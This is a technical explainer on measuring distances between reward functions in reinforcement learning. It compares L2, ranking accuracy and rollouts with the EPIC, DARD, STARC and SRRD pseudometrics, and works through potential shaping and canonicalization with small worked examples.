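# Measuring the distance between reward functions: EPIC, DARD, STARC and related pseudometrics

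## Reward functions, policies and the problem of comparing them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function sets the reward for each step, and so defines the task. Engineers often cannot write down a reward function that captures the task they have in mind, so they fit one to data instead. They then need to know how far the fitted function is from the one they wanted. A reward-function distance measures this with a single number, which should be small when acting on one function is about as good as acting on the other. Comparing the rewards directly is a poor way to measure this, because two reward functions can differ at every step and still lead an agent to the same behavior, or be nearly identical and lead it to opposite behavior.

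### States, actions and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. A transition is a triple (s, a, s′) in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition. The agent's policy, usually written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

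*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates these terms with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, and the actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One possible policy turns the heater on below 70° and off at or above it.

The return of a run is its total discounted reward, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Both the policy and the environment can be random, so policies are ranked by their expected return, J(π). The value function V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows π from there. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the standard result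 that there is a deterministic policy with the highest value in every state.

For example, suppose the room starts at 65°, gains two degrees per step with the heater on and loses two with it off. Suppose also that γ is 0.9 and that the reward for each step depends on the temperature at its end. Lambert's policy takes the room to 67°, 69°, 71°, 69°, 71° and so on. The first step gives no reward and every later step gives a reward of 1, so the return is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, the most that any policy can reach from that start. The value of the state 69° under the same policy is 10, because every step from there gives a reward of 1.

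Now suppose that a reward function fitted to data has the target slightly wrong, at 68° instead of 70°. The best policy for this reward keeps the room moving between 67° and 69°. Under the true reward, only the steps that end at 69° count, and the return is about 4.74. Regret is the return lost, under the true reward, when an agent follows a policy chosen using another reward; here it is 9 − 4.74 = 4.26. Because this figure depends on the units of the reward, Skalse (2025), in the post *STARC*, divides regret by the gap between the highest and lowest expected return that any policy can get. A thermostat that never heats gets 0, so the gap is 9 and the normalized regret is 0.47, which means the two-degree error loses almost half of the achievable return.

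### How rewards come from data

Demonstrations are one source of data. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which an expert's behavior would be optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), saw it as a way to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that succeed at a task. The problem has no unique answer, since many reward functions make the same behavior optimal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists two common remedies. Maximum-margin methods look for a reward that separates the expert's policy from worse ones, and maximum-entropy methods select the least committal reward that fits the demonstrations.

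People can also supply comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) describes the standard method for language models, in which an annotator picks the better of two answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt and a reward r is learned to predict the choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that y₁ wins is exp r(y₁) / (exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂)), so an answer whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding the same constant to both therefore changes no prediction, which means that this data too does not fully determine the reward. The most direct source is numerical labels for individual steps, to which an engineer can fit a reward by ordinary regression.

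All three routes produce a learned reward function, often a neural network too complicated to check by reading. Someone then has to decide whether it is close enough to the reward people intended.

### Subtracting one reward from the other

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples to show that the L2 distance is a poor measure of how differently two reward functions rank policies. The L2 distance is the square root of the average of (R₁(s, a, s′) − R₂(s, a, s′))² over some chosen distribution of transitions. In the first example, multiplying R by a positive constant c multiplies every policy's return by c, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, but the L2 distance between R and cR grows without limit as c grows. In the second, εR and −εR rank all policies in opposite orders (unless R makes all policies equal), but the L2 distance between them shrinks to zero as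 ε does.

The thermostat shows how badly this can mislead. Take four transitions with equal weight, ending at 65°, 67°, 69° and 71°.

| Pair of reward functions | L2 distance | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|
| True reward and 100 times the true reward | about 70 | none |
| True reward and the reward with its target at 68° | about 0.71 | normalized regret of 0.47 |
| 0.01 times the true reward and −0.01 times the true reward | about 0.014 | the second rewards keeping the room out of the comfortable range |

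The L2 distance puts the three pairs in exactly the wrong order. Rescaling both rewards to a common size would fix the first and last rows, but rewards can also differ in other ways that don't affect behavior. One is potential shaping, which adds a term whose total effect on the return does not depend on what the agent does after the start. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, raise the same objection to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of difference between probability distributions.

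### Accuracy on a test set

Practitioners who train language models mostly hold back some human comparisons instead and count how often the learned reward ranks the pair correctly. Ranking accuracy ignores scale, which removes the worst fault of the L2 distance. Skalse and colleagues object that a measured accuracy holds only for the distribution of the test data, and that optimizing a reward necessarily moves the agent away from that distribution. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a small example with one state, a two-dimensional action and a tiny neural network as the reward model. The network accurately ranks actions from the initial policy, but its accuracy drops quickly as training changes the policy, and the true reward first rises and then falls.

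Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on a benchmark, then used each one to pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the performance of the chosen answers. The scores predicted performance much less well when they used 17 reward models to train language models. Reward models with top scores often failed to improve the language model being trained if the two came from different base models.

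Distribution shift is probably not the whole explanation. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of one to three billion parameters with 13 reward models each and measured the reward models' accuracy on the training prompts. The correlation between this accuracy and the improvement after training stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because another reward model stood in for true human preferences. But accuracy also counts all ranking mistakes equally, whichever answers they concern, and there is no reason to expect them to affect training equally.

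### Training a policy and scoring it

The third approach, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, is to train a policy on the learned reward, run it, and judge the results. Benchmarks usually judge them by the true reward. This measures regret directly, though the accuracy depends on how well the policy is trained. It also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate reward needs its own training run. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, add that running an experimental policy is often unacceptable in settings such as driving or healthcare.

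A bad score may also mean that the reward is wrong, or that the reward is right but training failed. Gleave and colleagues call the second case a false negative. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers a language model is likely to produce, the training objective is nearly flat and progress can be arbitrarily slow, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Someone who judged this reward model by the policy after a fixed amount of training would reject it despite its correct ranking. Slow training does matter to a user who plans to train on the reward, and Shang and colleagues criticize existing reward distances for leaving it out. But whether a reward expresses the right goal and whether it is easy to learn from are separate questions, and the rollout method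 combines both in one number.

False positives are the more dangerous error. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach three states, A, B and C, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward also ranks A first, but it ranks C above B. Suppose the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1, and the agent chooses one state in which to finish. It goes to A and earns a true reward of 2, the highest available, so its regret is zero and the learned reward passes the test. In a new environment where A is out of reach, the agent goes to C and earns 0, although B would have given 1. Since 0 and 1 are now the only possible returns, its normalized regret is 1, the maximum. The learned reward had B and C in the wrong order from the beginning, but this had no effect on behavior while the agent could reach A.

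Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy in one environment and different ones in another, even if both environments have the same states. Gleave and colleagues show this with two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, the two have the same optimal policy, so a rollout cannot distinguish them. If the floor is slippery, their optimal policies differ, because the best policy for Cliff leaves the middle row for the top one, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4. A rollout is good evidence about one policy in one environment, but evidence about the reward function itself requires comparing the functions directly. Gleave and colleagues recommend reporting such a comparison alongside the policy's score.

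### What kind of distance is suitable

A metric, the strict mathematical form of a distance, is zero only between an object and itself. That condition is too strict for reward functions. The thermostat's reward and the same reward times 100 are different functions, but an agent's choices never depend on which of them it has, so the distance between them should be zero.

A pseudometric allows this. It is a function d that assigns a number of zero or more to every pair of objects and satisfies three conditions:

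- d(x, x) = 0;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x);
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality.

Under a pseudometric, two different objects can be at distance zero. The triangle inequality implies that they are also the same distance from everything else. If d(x, y) = 0, then d(x, z) ≤ d(y, z), and by the same argument d(y, z) ≤ d(x, z). Equivalent reward functions therefore behave like a single point, and it makes no difference which of them was learned.

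Gleave and colleagues point out that the triangle inequality also has a practical use. Suppose the true reward R is hard to evaluate, perhaps because each value requires a human judgment. A benchmark's creators can do that work once, to fit a proxy P that is easy to evaluate and satisfies d(R, P) ≤ ε. Every later candidate L then needs a comparison only with the proxy, because d(L, P) − ε ≤ d(L, R) ≤ d(L, P) + ε. With ε = 0.05, a candidate at distance 0.20 from the proxy lies between 0.15 and 0.25 from the true reward. A second candidate at 0.40 from the proxy is certainly farther from the true reward than the first, but one at 0.28 might not be, because the order is guaranteed only when the two measured distances differ by more than 2ε. These bounds depend on ε, and establishing it requires comparing the proxy with the true reward at least once.

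Four proposals supply pseudometrics of this kind. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison; Gleave et al., 2020) removes potential shaping from both rewards and then measures how closely the results correlate. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance; Wulfe et al., 2022) uses a model of the environment to keep the comparison close to transitions that can occur. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse et al., 2023) is a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike, and that give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance; Nyanhongo et al., 2025) modifies EPIC's method for data that contains only a small share of the possible transitions.

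## Deciding which reward functions count as the same

A pseudometric can assign distance zero to two different reward functions, so its designer has to decide which pairs to treat as the same. If the designer treats too few pairs as the same, the distance will be large between rewards that could never lead an agent to act differently, and if too many, it will be zero between rewards that could. An environment small enough to check by hand can show what this decision involves.

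### A two-state example

The environment has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. Stay keeps the agent where it is, and switch moves it to the other state. The discount factor γ is 0.5. The three reward functions below depend only on the state the agent leaves and the state it reaches.

| Reward | 0→0 | 0→1 | 1→0 | 1→1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (pays 1 for arriving in state 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
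| B | 0 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| C (pays 1 for staying put) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There are four deterministic policies. Starting from state 0, they earn these returns:

| Policy | Under A | Under B | Under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in 0, stay in 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Switch in both | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| Stay in both | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in 0, switch in 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A rewards the agent for staying in state 1 and B penalizes the agent for it, but the two give identical returns from state 0. The best policy for both is to move to state 1 and stay there. Its return is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 under A and 3 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 2 under B.

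C is closer to A than B is in L2 distance, at about 0.71 against 2.45 with equal weight on the four transitions. But the best policy for C is to stay put in every state. From state 0, this policy earns 0 under A, where the maximum is 2, so its normalized regret is 1. From state 1, it earns the maximum of 2, so you would not see the problem in a rollout that started there.

### Why potential shaping changes no decision

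B is A with potential shaping added. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition. Here Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 4, so 0→1 gains 0.5 × 4 = 2, 1→0 loses 4, and 1→1 loses 4 − 2 = 2.

To see the effect on the return, add up the discounted shaping terms over a run of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

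The potential of each intermediate state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the run goes on, and shaping only subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return. The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount. This is why *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares shaping to a conservative force in physics, for which only the end points of a path matter.

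Taking expectations shows that the value function of any policy π under the shaped reward is V^π(s) − Φ(s). In the example, staying in state 1 forever is worth 2 under A and 2 − 4 = −2 under B.

Klassen (2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell that introduced the method, reaches the same result by comparing the actions available in each state. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Adding the shaping term to the reward changes Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action remains best by the same margin.

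Ng, Harada and Russell wanted to speed up learning by rewarding an agent for progress, but such rewards can easily encourage the wrong behavior. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that their bicycle-riding agent, rewarded for driving toward the goal, rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius. In a similar example from Klassen's slides, a bicycle rider receives −1 for every step and a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. One step forward and one step back then earn 3 − 2 = 1, so the rider can collect unlimited reward by repeating them without ever reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping also subtracts 3 when the rider steps back, so the loop earns −2, as it did without the bonus.

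### Scaling, constants and the converse

Positive scaling does not change the ranking of policies, as in the thermostat example, and neither does a constant shift. Adding c to the reward of every step adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every return, so adding 1 to A raises all its returns by 2. Gleave and colleagues point out that a constant shift is a case of shaping, because a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state produces c per step. This requires γ below 1, because without discounting an endless run would collect an infinite amount.

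The γ in the shaping term must also match the agent's γ. If the agent's γ rises to 0.9 but B's rewards stay the same, staying in state 1 forever gives a total discounted reward of −10, while leaving it gives −4 once. The best policy for B is then to go to state 0 and stay there, which is the worst possible policy for A.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a term F is not potential shaping, then R and R + F have no optimal policy in common for some reward R and some transition probabilities. Jenner and colleagues help explain why by proving that a bounded term which adds the same total to every endless run from a given state must be potential shaping. Any other bounded term F therefore adds more to one run than to another from the same state. If R gives the second run a higher total, but by a smaller margin, adding F gives the first run the higher total.

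The original proof assumed that any state might follow any other. Jenner and colleagues make a much weaker assumption, that wherever two next states are possible, the agent might have a separate action leading to each. So an engineer who knows that the environment is a grid, but not where its walls are, can still safely add only shaping to the reward.

In the two-state example, the transitions that stay in the same state can be used to test for shaping. Shaping adds (γ − 1)Φ(s) to them, so the difference between two rewards on these transitions determines Φ. B − A is 0 on 0→0 and −2 on 1→1, so Φ(0) must be 0 and Φ(1) must be 4. These potentials also give the correct differences on the other two transitions, so B differs from A only by shaping. C − A is 1 on 0→0 and 0 on 1→1, so Φ(0) would have to be −2 and Φ(1) would have to be 0. Shaping would then add 2 to the transition 0→1, but C − A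 is −1 there, so shaping can't account for the difference between C and A.

### Runs that end

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) drops out of the proof because the run never ends. In a finite episode it remains, and it depends on the policy because the policy affects the final state. Suppose the agent takes a single step from state 0. Under A, switching earns 1 and staying earns 0. Shaping with Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = −4 lowers the reward for switching by 2, to −1, so staying becomes the better choice.

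The usual remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that shaping subtracts each state's potential at the next transition, which a terminal state does not have. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately allows nonzero terminal potentials, because with zero potentials all episodes that miss the goal have the same return. In the hope of learning faster, the method gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves optimal policies.

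A time limit that only interrupts a run distorts the return less when it is long, because discounting shrinks the potential left at the cutoff. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, which leaves at most about 4% of the largest potential.

A comparison of rewards for an episodic task should therefore ignore differences due to potential shaping only if the potential is zero in terminal states. Adding a constant to the reward can also change the optimal policy here, since a bonus at every step rewards the agent for prolonging the episode.

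### Redistributing reward across next states

Shaping and scaling are safe whatever the transition probabilities are. When the probabilities are known, more rewards become interchangeable. Suppose that switching in state 0 now fails one time in five and leaves the agent where it was. Reward A gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, which averages 0.8 per attempt. Another reward might give 0 for a success and 4 for a failure, which also averages 0.8. Although the second reward favors failure, the two are interchangeable because the agent can only choose whether to try, not whether the attempt succeeds, and only the average affects that choice.

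Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this change S′-redistribution. Two rewards differ by S′-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)],

where S′ is the random next state. Impossible transitions have no weight in these averages, so their rewards can be anything. In the original two-state environment stay never leads from 0 to 1, and a reward of 1,000 for the transition (0, stay, 1) would change nothing.

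S′-redistribution preserves less than shaping does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that shaping and positive scaling correspond exactly to shifting and rescaling the returns of individual runs, so they never change which of two runs from the same state is better. Redistribution can change this. Under A, a run in which the first attempt succeeds is better than one in which it fails, but under the redistributed reward it is worse.

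The equivalence also depends on the failure rate. If switching in state 0 failed four times in five, each attempt would earn an average of 3.2 under the redistributed reward. An agent in state 1 should still stay there under A, but under the redistributed reward it would do best to go back to state 0 and keep trying to switch, which is worth about 2.91, compared with 2 for staying.

### Which rewards rank all policies alike

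Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The result is for a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can reach every state.

The "if" part follows from the arguments above. For the "only if" part, let r(s, a) be the average reward of action a in state s. A policy's expected return is a sum of these averages, each weighted by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a in s. The possible sets of weights form a convex region, and the return is linear in the weights. If two linear functions order the points of a convex region the same way, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So after rescaling, the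 averages of the two rewards can differ only by a term that adds the same amount to every policy's return, and that term must be shaping. Any remaining difference leaves every r(s, a) unchanged, so it is S′-redistribution.

This removes most of the information in a reward function. In the two-state environment, a reward consists of eight numbers, one for each triple (s, a, s′). Four of them are for impossible transitions, shaping accounts for two more, and scaling accounts for one. The remaining number determines the ordering of the policies, except in the special case where all policies are equally good.

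### Every environment or one

Gleave and colleagues use a stricter notion of equivalence that does not depend on the environment. Two rewards are equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping with a bounded potential. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for all transition probabilities and starting states, as long as γ stays the same. This definition suits an engineer who will use a reward somewhere other than where it was learned, or who does not know the dynamics. However, it treats some rewards as distinct even though the difference between them can't affect behavior in the environment at hand. For example, it distinguishes A from a copy of A with 1,000 added to (0, stay, 1).

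Equivalence within one environment treats that pair as the same, but it is only as reliable as the transition model it uses. In the example with the unreliable switch, if the modeled failure rate were far enough from the true one, the two rewards would require different behavior. EPIC is based on equivalence across all environments and STARC on equivalence within one, so they can give different results for the same two rewards even when both are computed correctly.

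The environment-free notion is slightly too strict, because it separates some rewards that rank policies alike in every environment. Skalse and Abate give an example in which only one action in one state s₁ earns any reward. R₁ gives 1 if the agent remains in s₁ and 0.5 if it moves to s₂, while R₂ gives 0.5 and 1. No combination of shaping and scaling turns one into the other. If the agent remains in s₁ with probability 0.8, the action's expected reward is 0.9 under R₁ and 0.6 under R₂. The ratio varies with the probability but is always positive, so within each environment the two rewards differ in expectation only by a positive scale factor. The example does not contradict the converse proved by Ng, Harada and Russell, which concerns adding the same term to every possible reward. Adding R₂ − R₁ to some other reward could well change its optimal policies.

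### The best policy or the whole ordering

A weaker requirement is that two rewards have the same optimal policies, even if they rank other policies differently. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe all the changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies in a given environment. The new reward can give each state any optimal value, as long as the actions that were optimal before achieve that value and all other actions achieve less.

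Reward functions with the same optimal policy can still rank other policies very differently. If A gives −10 instead of 0 for moving from state 1 to state 0, the optimal policy stays the same, but the return from state 0 of always switching drops from 4/3 to −16/3, which moves that policy from second place to last. This matters unless training is certain to find the optimal policy. Training often stops short of it, so the full ordering of policies is usually the safer standard for judging a learned reward.

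A distance based on the full policy ordering can be unfair to a learned reward, depending on the data it was learned from. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out how much an unlimited amount of each kind of data could reveal. Comparisons between pieces of runs, under the Bradley–Terry model, determine the reward completely except on impossible transitions. Demonstrations by an expert who makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often, determine it up to shaping and S′-redistribution, which is enough to recover the policy ordering. Demonstrations by a perfect expert determine only which policies are optimal. A method that learns from perfect demonstrations may therefore do as well as its data allow and still be far from the true reward under such a distance.

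### Equivalent rewards that are not equally easy to learn from

None of these notions of sameness takes into account training, which shaping can affect. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for some learning algorithms, a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with the potential added to its Q estimates. Shaping therefore gives these learners a different starting point, which may be better or worse. If Φ equals the optimal value function, every state has value zero under the shaped reward and optimal play, and the agent can pick the best action by looking one step ahead.

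In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) have a small vision-language model compare images of a task, and they learn a potential from its answers. Because the potential is used only for shaping, wrong answers can slow learning but can't change which policies are optimal, as they could if the model's preferences served directly as the reward.

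The differences in training can be large. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train agents to cross a small grid with a line of lava that has one gap. The original reward is given only for reaching the goal. Two shaped versions add potentials based on the distance to the goal, measured in a straight line or along the shortest open path. Apart from the small remainder at the time limit, all three rewards rank policies the same way. With ten runs each and a 7 × 7 view of the grid, the success rate averaged over training was 0.84 with the shortest-path potential, 0.56 without shaping and 0.45 with the straight-line potential. The shortest-path potential did significantly better than the straight-line one (p = 0.014), but the difference between the straight-line potential and no shaping could easily be chance.

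Early in training, agents with the straight-line potential also died in the lava in 53% of episodes, compared with 23% without shaping, probably because terminal states have zero potential. All other potentials in this experiment are negative, so stepping into lava halfway to the goal gives an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step toward the goal gives about 0.12. The shaping terms add up to the same total over a whole episode whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, but early in training the agent's behavior does not yet reflect this.

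On an easier grid, with a wall instead of lava and a 5 × 5 view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, although every run without shaping learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small bonus this potential adds at every step, even when the agent stands still. They shifted the potential so that the bonus became a penalty, and 2 of 10 runs still failed. The experiments cover one algorithm and two small tasks, so the effects may be larger or smaller in other settings. But an engineer choosing between two rewards at distance zero from each other still has to find out which one trains better.

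## Computing the EPIC distance

EPIC gives distance zero to rewards that differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. It first canonicalizes each reward, replacing it with a standard version that is the same for all its shaped copies. It then compares the two standard versions using a correlation, which ignores their scale.

### Removing the shaping

To canonicalize a reward, choose a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. Draw two states S and S′ from the state distribution and an action A from the action distribution, all independently. Here A is a random action, not reward A of the two-state example. Let m(s) be E[R(s, A, S′)], the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are random, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over states. In this notation, Gleave and colleagues define the canonical reward as

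C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γm(s′) − γm̄.

Shaping R with a potential Φ changes all four terms:

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| −m(s) | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S′)] |
| γm(s′) | γ²E[Φ(S′)] − γΦ(s′) |
| −γm̄ | γE[Φ(S)] − γ²E[Φ(S′)] |

Subtracting m(s) cancels the potential of the state the agent leaves, and adding γm(s′) cancels the potential of the state it reaches. The two γ² terms also cancel. The remaining terms, γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)], sum to zero because S and S′ have the same distribution. Shaping therefore leaves the canonical reward unchanged.

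The term −γm̄ also removes constant shifts. If every reward rises by c, the first three terms together rise by c − c + γc = γc, and −γm̄ falls by the same amount.

The proof needs S and S′ to have the same distribution only in its last step. If their distributions differed, the remainder would be the same constant for every transition, and the correlation in EPIC's second stage would ignore it. It matters much more that the distribution of S′ does not depend on the state before it. If S′ were drawn from the environment's transition probabilities, the average potential of the next state would vary from state to state, so the terms containing E[Φ(S′)] would no longer cancel, and shaping would change the canonical reward. Independent draws avoid this, but they can combine states and actions into impossible transitions.

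Slides by Gleave and colleagues describe the canonical reward as the shaped and shifted version of R for which the average reward for leaving any state is zero. Only one such version exists when γ is below 1. If there were two, they would differ by shaping with some potential Φ, and γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) would be zero in every state s. Φ would then be a constant k with γk = k, so k would be zero and the two versions would be identical. Because the canonical reward is a shaped version of R, it ranks all policies in the same order as R.

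### The two-state example, canonicalized

In the two-state example, γ is 0.5 and the rewards depend only on the current and next states. With uniform distributions over states and actions, m(0) is the average of the rewards for 0→0 and 0→1, and m(1) is the average of the rewards for 1→0 and 1→1.

| Reward | m(0) | m(1) | m̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

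For B, the four canonical values are:

- 0→0: 0 − 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5
- 0→1: 3 − 1.5 − 1.25 + 0.25 = 0.5
- 1→0: −4 + 2.5 + 0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5
- 1→1: −1 + 2.5 − 1.25 + 0.25 = 0.5

For A and C, the average reward is the same in both states, so canonicalization subtracts 0.5 from every reward. A becomes −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, exactly like B. C becomes 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5.

### The Pearson distance

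Canonicalization does not remove scale, since the canonical version of 100 × A is 100 times that of A. EPIC therefore compares canonical rewards by their correlation, which positive scaling does not affect. The correlation ρ of X and Y is the average product of their standardized values, where a quantity is standardized by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Adding a constant to X shifts its mean by the same amount, and multiplying X by a positive number multiplies both its deviations from the mean and its standard deviation by that number. Neither changes the standardized values, so neither changes ρ.

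The multiplier has to be positive. Nyanhongo and colleagues state the rule for any constants, but a negative multiplier reverses the sign of the correlation. The sign should reverse, because −A ranks all policies in the opposite order from A.

The Pearson distance is the square root of (1 − ρ)/2. It is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.707 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Small distances require very high correlations. A correlation of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5, and a distance of 0.1 requires a correlation of 0.98.

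The square root makes the Pearson distance satisfy the triangle inequality. The average squared difference between two standardized quantities is 2 − 2ρ, so the Pearson distance is half the L2 distance between them, and L2 distances satisfy the inequality. Without the root, the inequality can fail. For example, the canonical versions of A and C have a correlation of 0, and each has a correlation of 0.707 with the canonical version of A + C. Without the root, the distance from A to C would be 0.5, but the distances from A to A + C and from A + C to C would be about 0.146 each, or 0.293 in total.

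The raw rewards show why the Pearson distance alone is not enough. With equal weight on the four transitions, A has mean 0.5 and B has mean −0.5.

| | 0→0 | 0→1 | 1→0 | 1→1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus its mean | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B minus its mean | 0.5 | 3.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Product | −0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | −0.25 |

The products average 0.75, and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 2.5. The correlation is therefore 0.75 / (0.5 × 2.5) = 0.6, and the distance is √0.2 = 0.447, even though A and B give every policy the same return from state 0. Canonicalization makes the two rewards identical, so the correlation becomes 1 and the distance 0. For A and C, the products of the canonical values are −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. These average 0, so the distance is √0.5 = 0.707.

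This reverses the order given by the L2 distance on the raw rewards, which puts C closer to A than B is.

### The full definition

The EPIC distance between R₁ and R₂ is the Pearson distance between C(R₁)(S, A, S′) and C(R₂)(S, A, S′), where (S, A, S′) is sampled from a coverage distribution over transitions. This distribution can differ from the state and action distributions used for canonicalization. The example above uses uniform distributions for both.

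Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC is a pseudometric, that it lies between 0 and 1, and that replacing either reward with an equivalent one does not change it. They also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, under conditions on the coverage distribution. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a distance of zero implies that two rewards are equivalent, provided the coverage distribution gives every triple (s, a, s′) positive probability. This is because zero distance means the canonical rewards have a correlation of 1, so one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and the original rewards can differ only by scaling and shaping.

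The distance is undefined if either canonical reward is constant over the coverage distribution, because its standard deviation is then zero. This happens for any reward that consists only of shaping, under which all policies are equally good.

The L2 distance gives sensible answers once shaping and scale are removed, and EPIC can be computed from it. Gleave and colleagues show that if the coverage distribution draws its states and actions independently from the distributions used for canonicalization, EPIC equals half the L2 distance between the canonical rewards after each is divided by its L2 norm. The canonical rewards of A and C each have an L2 norm of 0.5. Dividing by it gives −1, 1, −1, 1 and 1, −1, −1, 1, which are √2 apart, so the EPIC distance is again 0.707.

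### Two rewards with the same best policy

Gleave and colleagues computed exact EPIC distances between hand-written rewards on a three-by-three grid, with γ = 0.99. The distance between Sparse and Dense is 0, even though they look very different, because Dense is a scaled and shaped version of Sparse. Path and Cliff, the pair that a rollout can't distinguish when every move succeeds, are 0.27 apart, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

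If the agent will only act optimally on a floor where every move succeeds, the distance of 0.27 reflects a difference that doesn't affect its behavior. But EPIC compares rewards for use under any transition probabilities, and on a slippery floor Path and Cliff require different routes. A distance of zero would wrongly imply that they are interchangeable.

The same thing can happen in the two-state example. The version of A that gives −10 for moving from state 1 to state 0 has the same best policy as A, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.46. Now suppose that when the agent tries to stay in state 1, it moves to state 0 30% of the time. Under the changed reward, being in state 1 is then worth about −3.5, so going there from state 0 is worth 1 − 0.5 × 3.5, or about −0.8. The agent does better to stay in state 0 and earn nothing, whereas under A it should still go to state 1.

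### Comparing the returns of whole episodes

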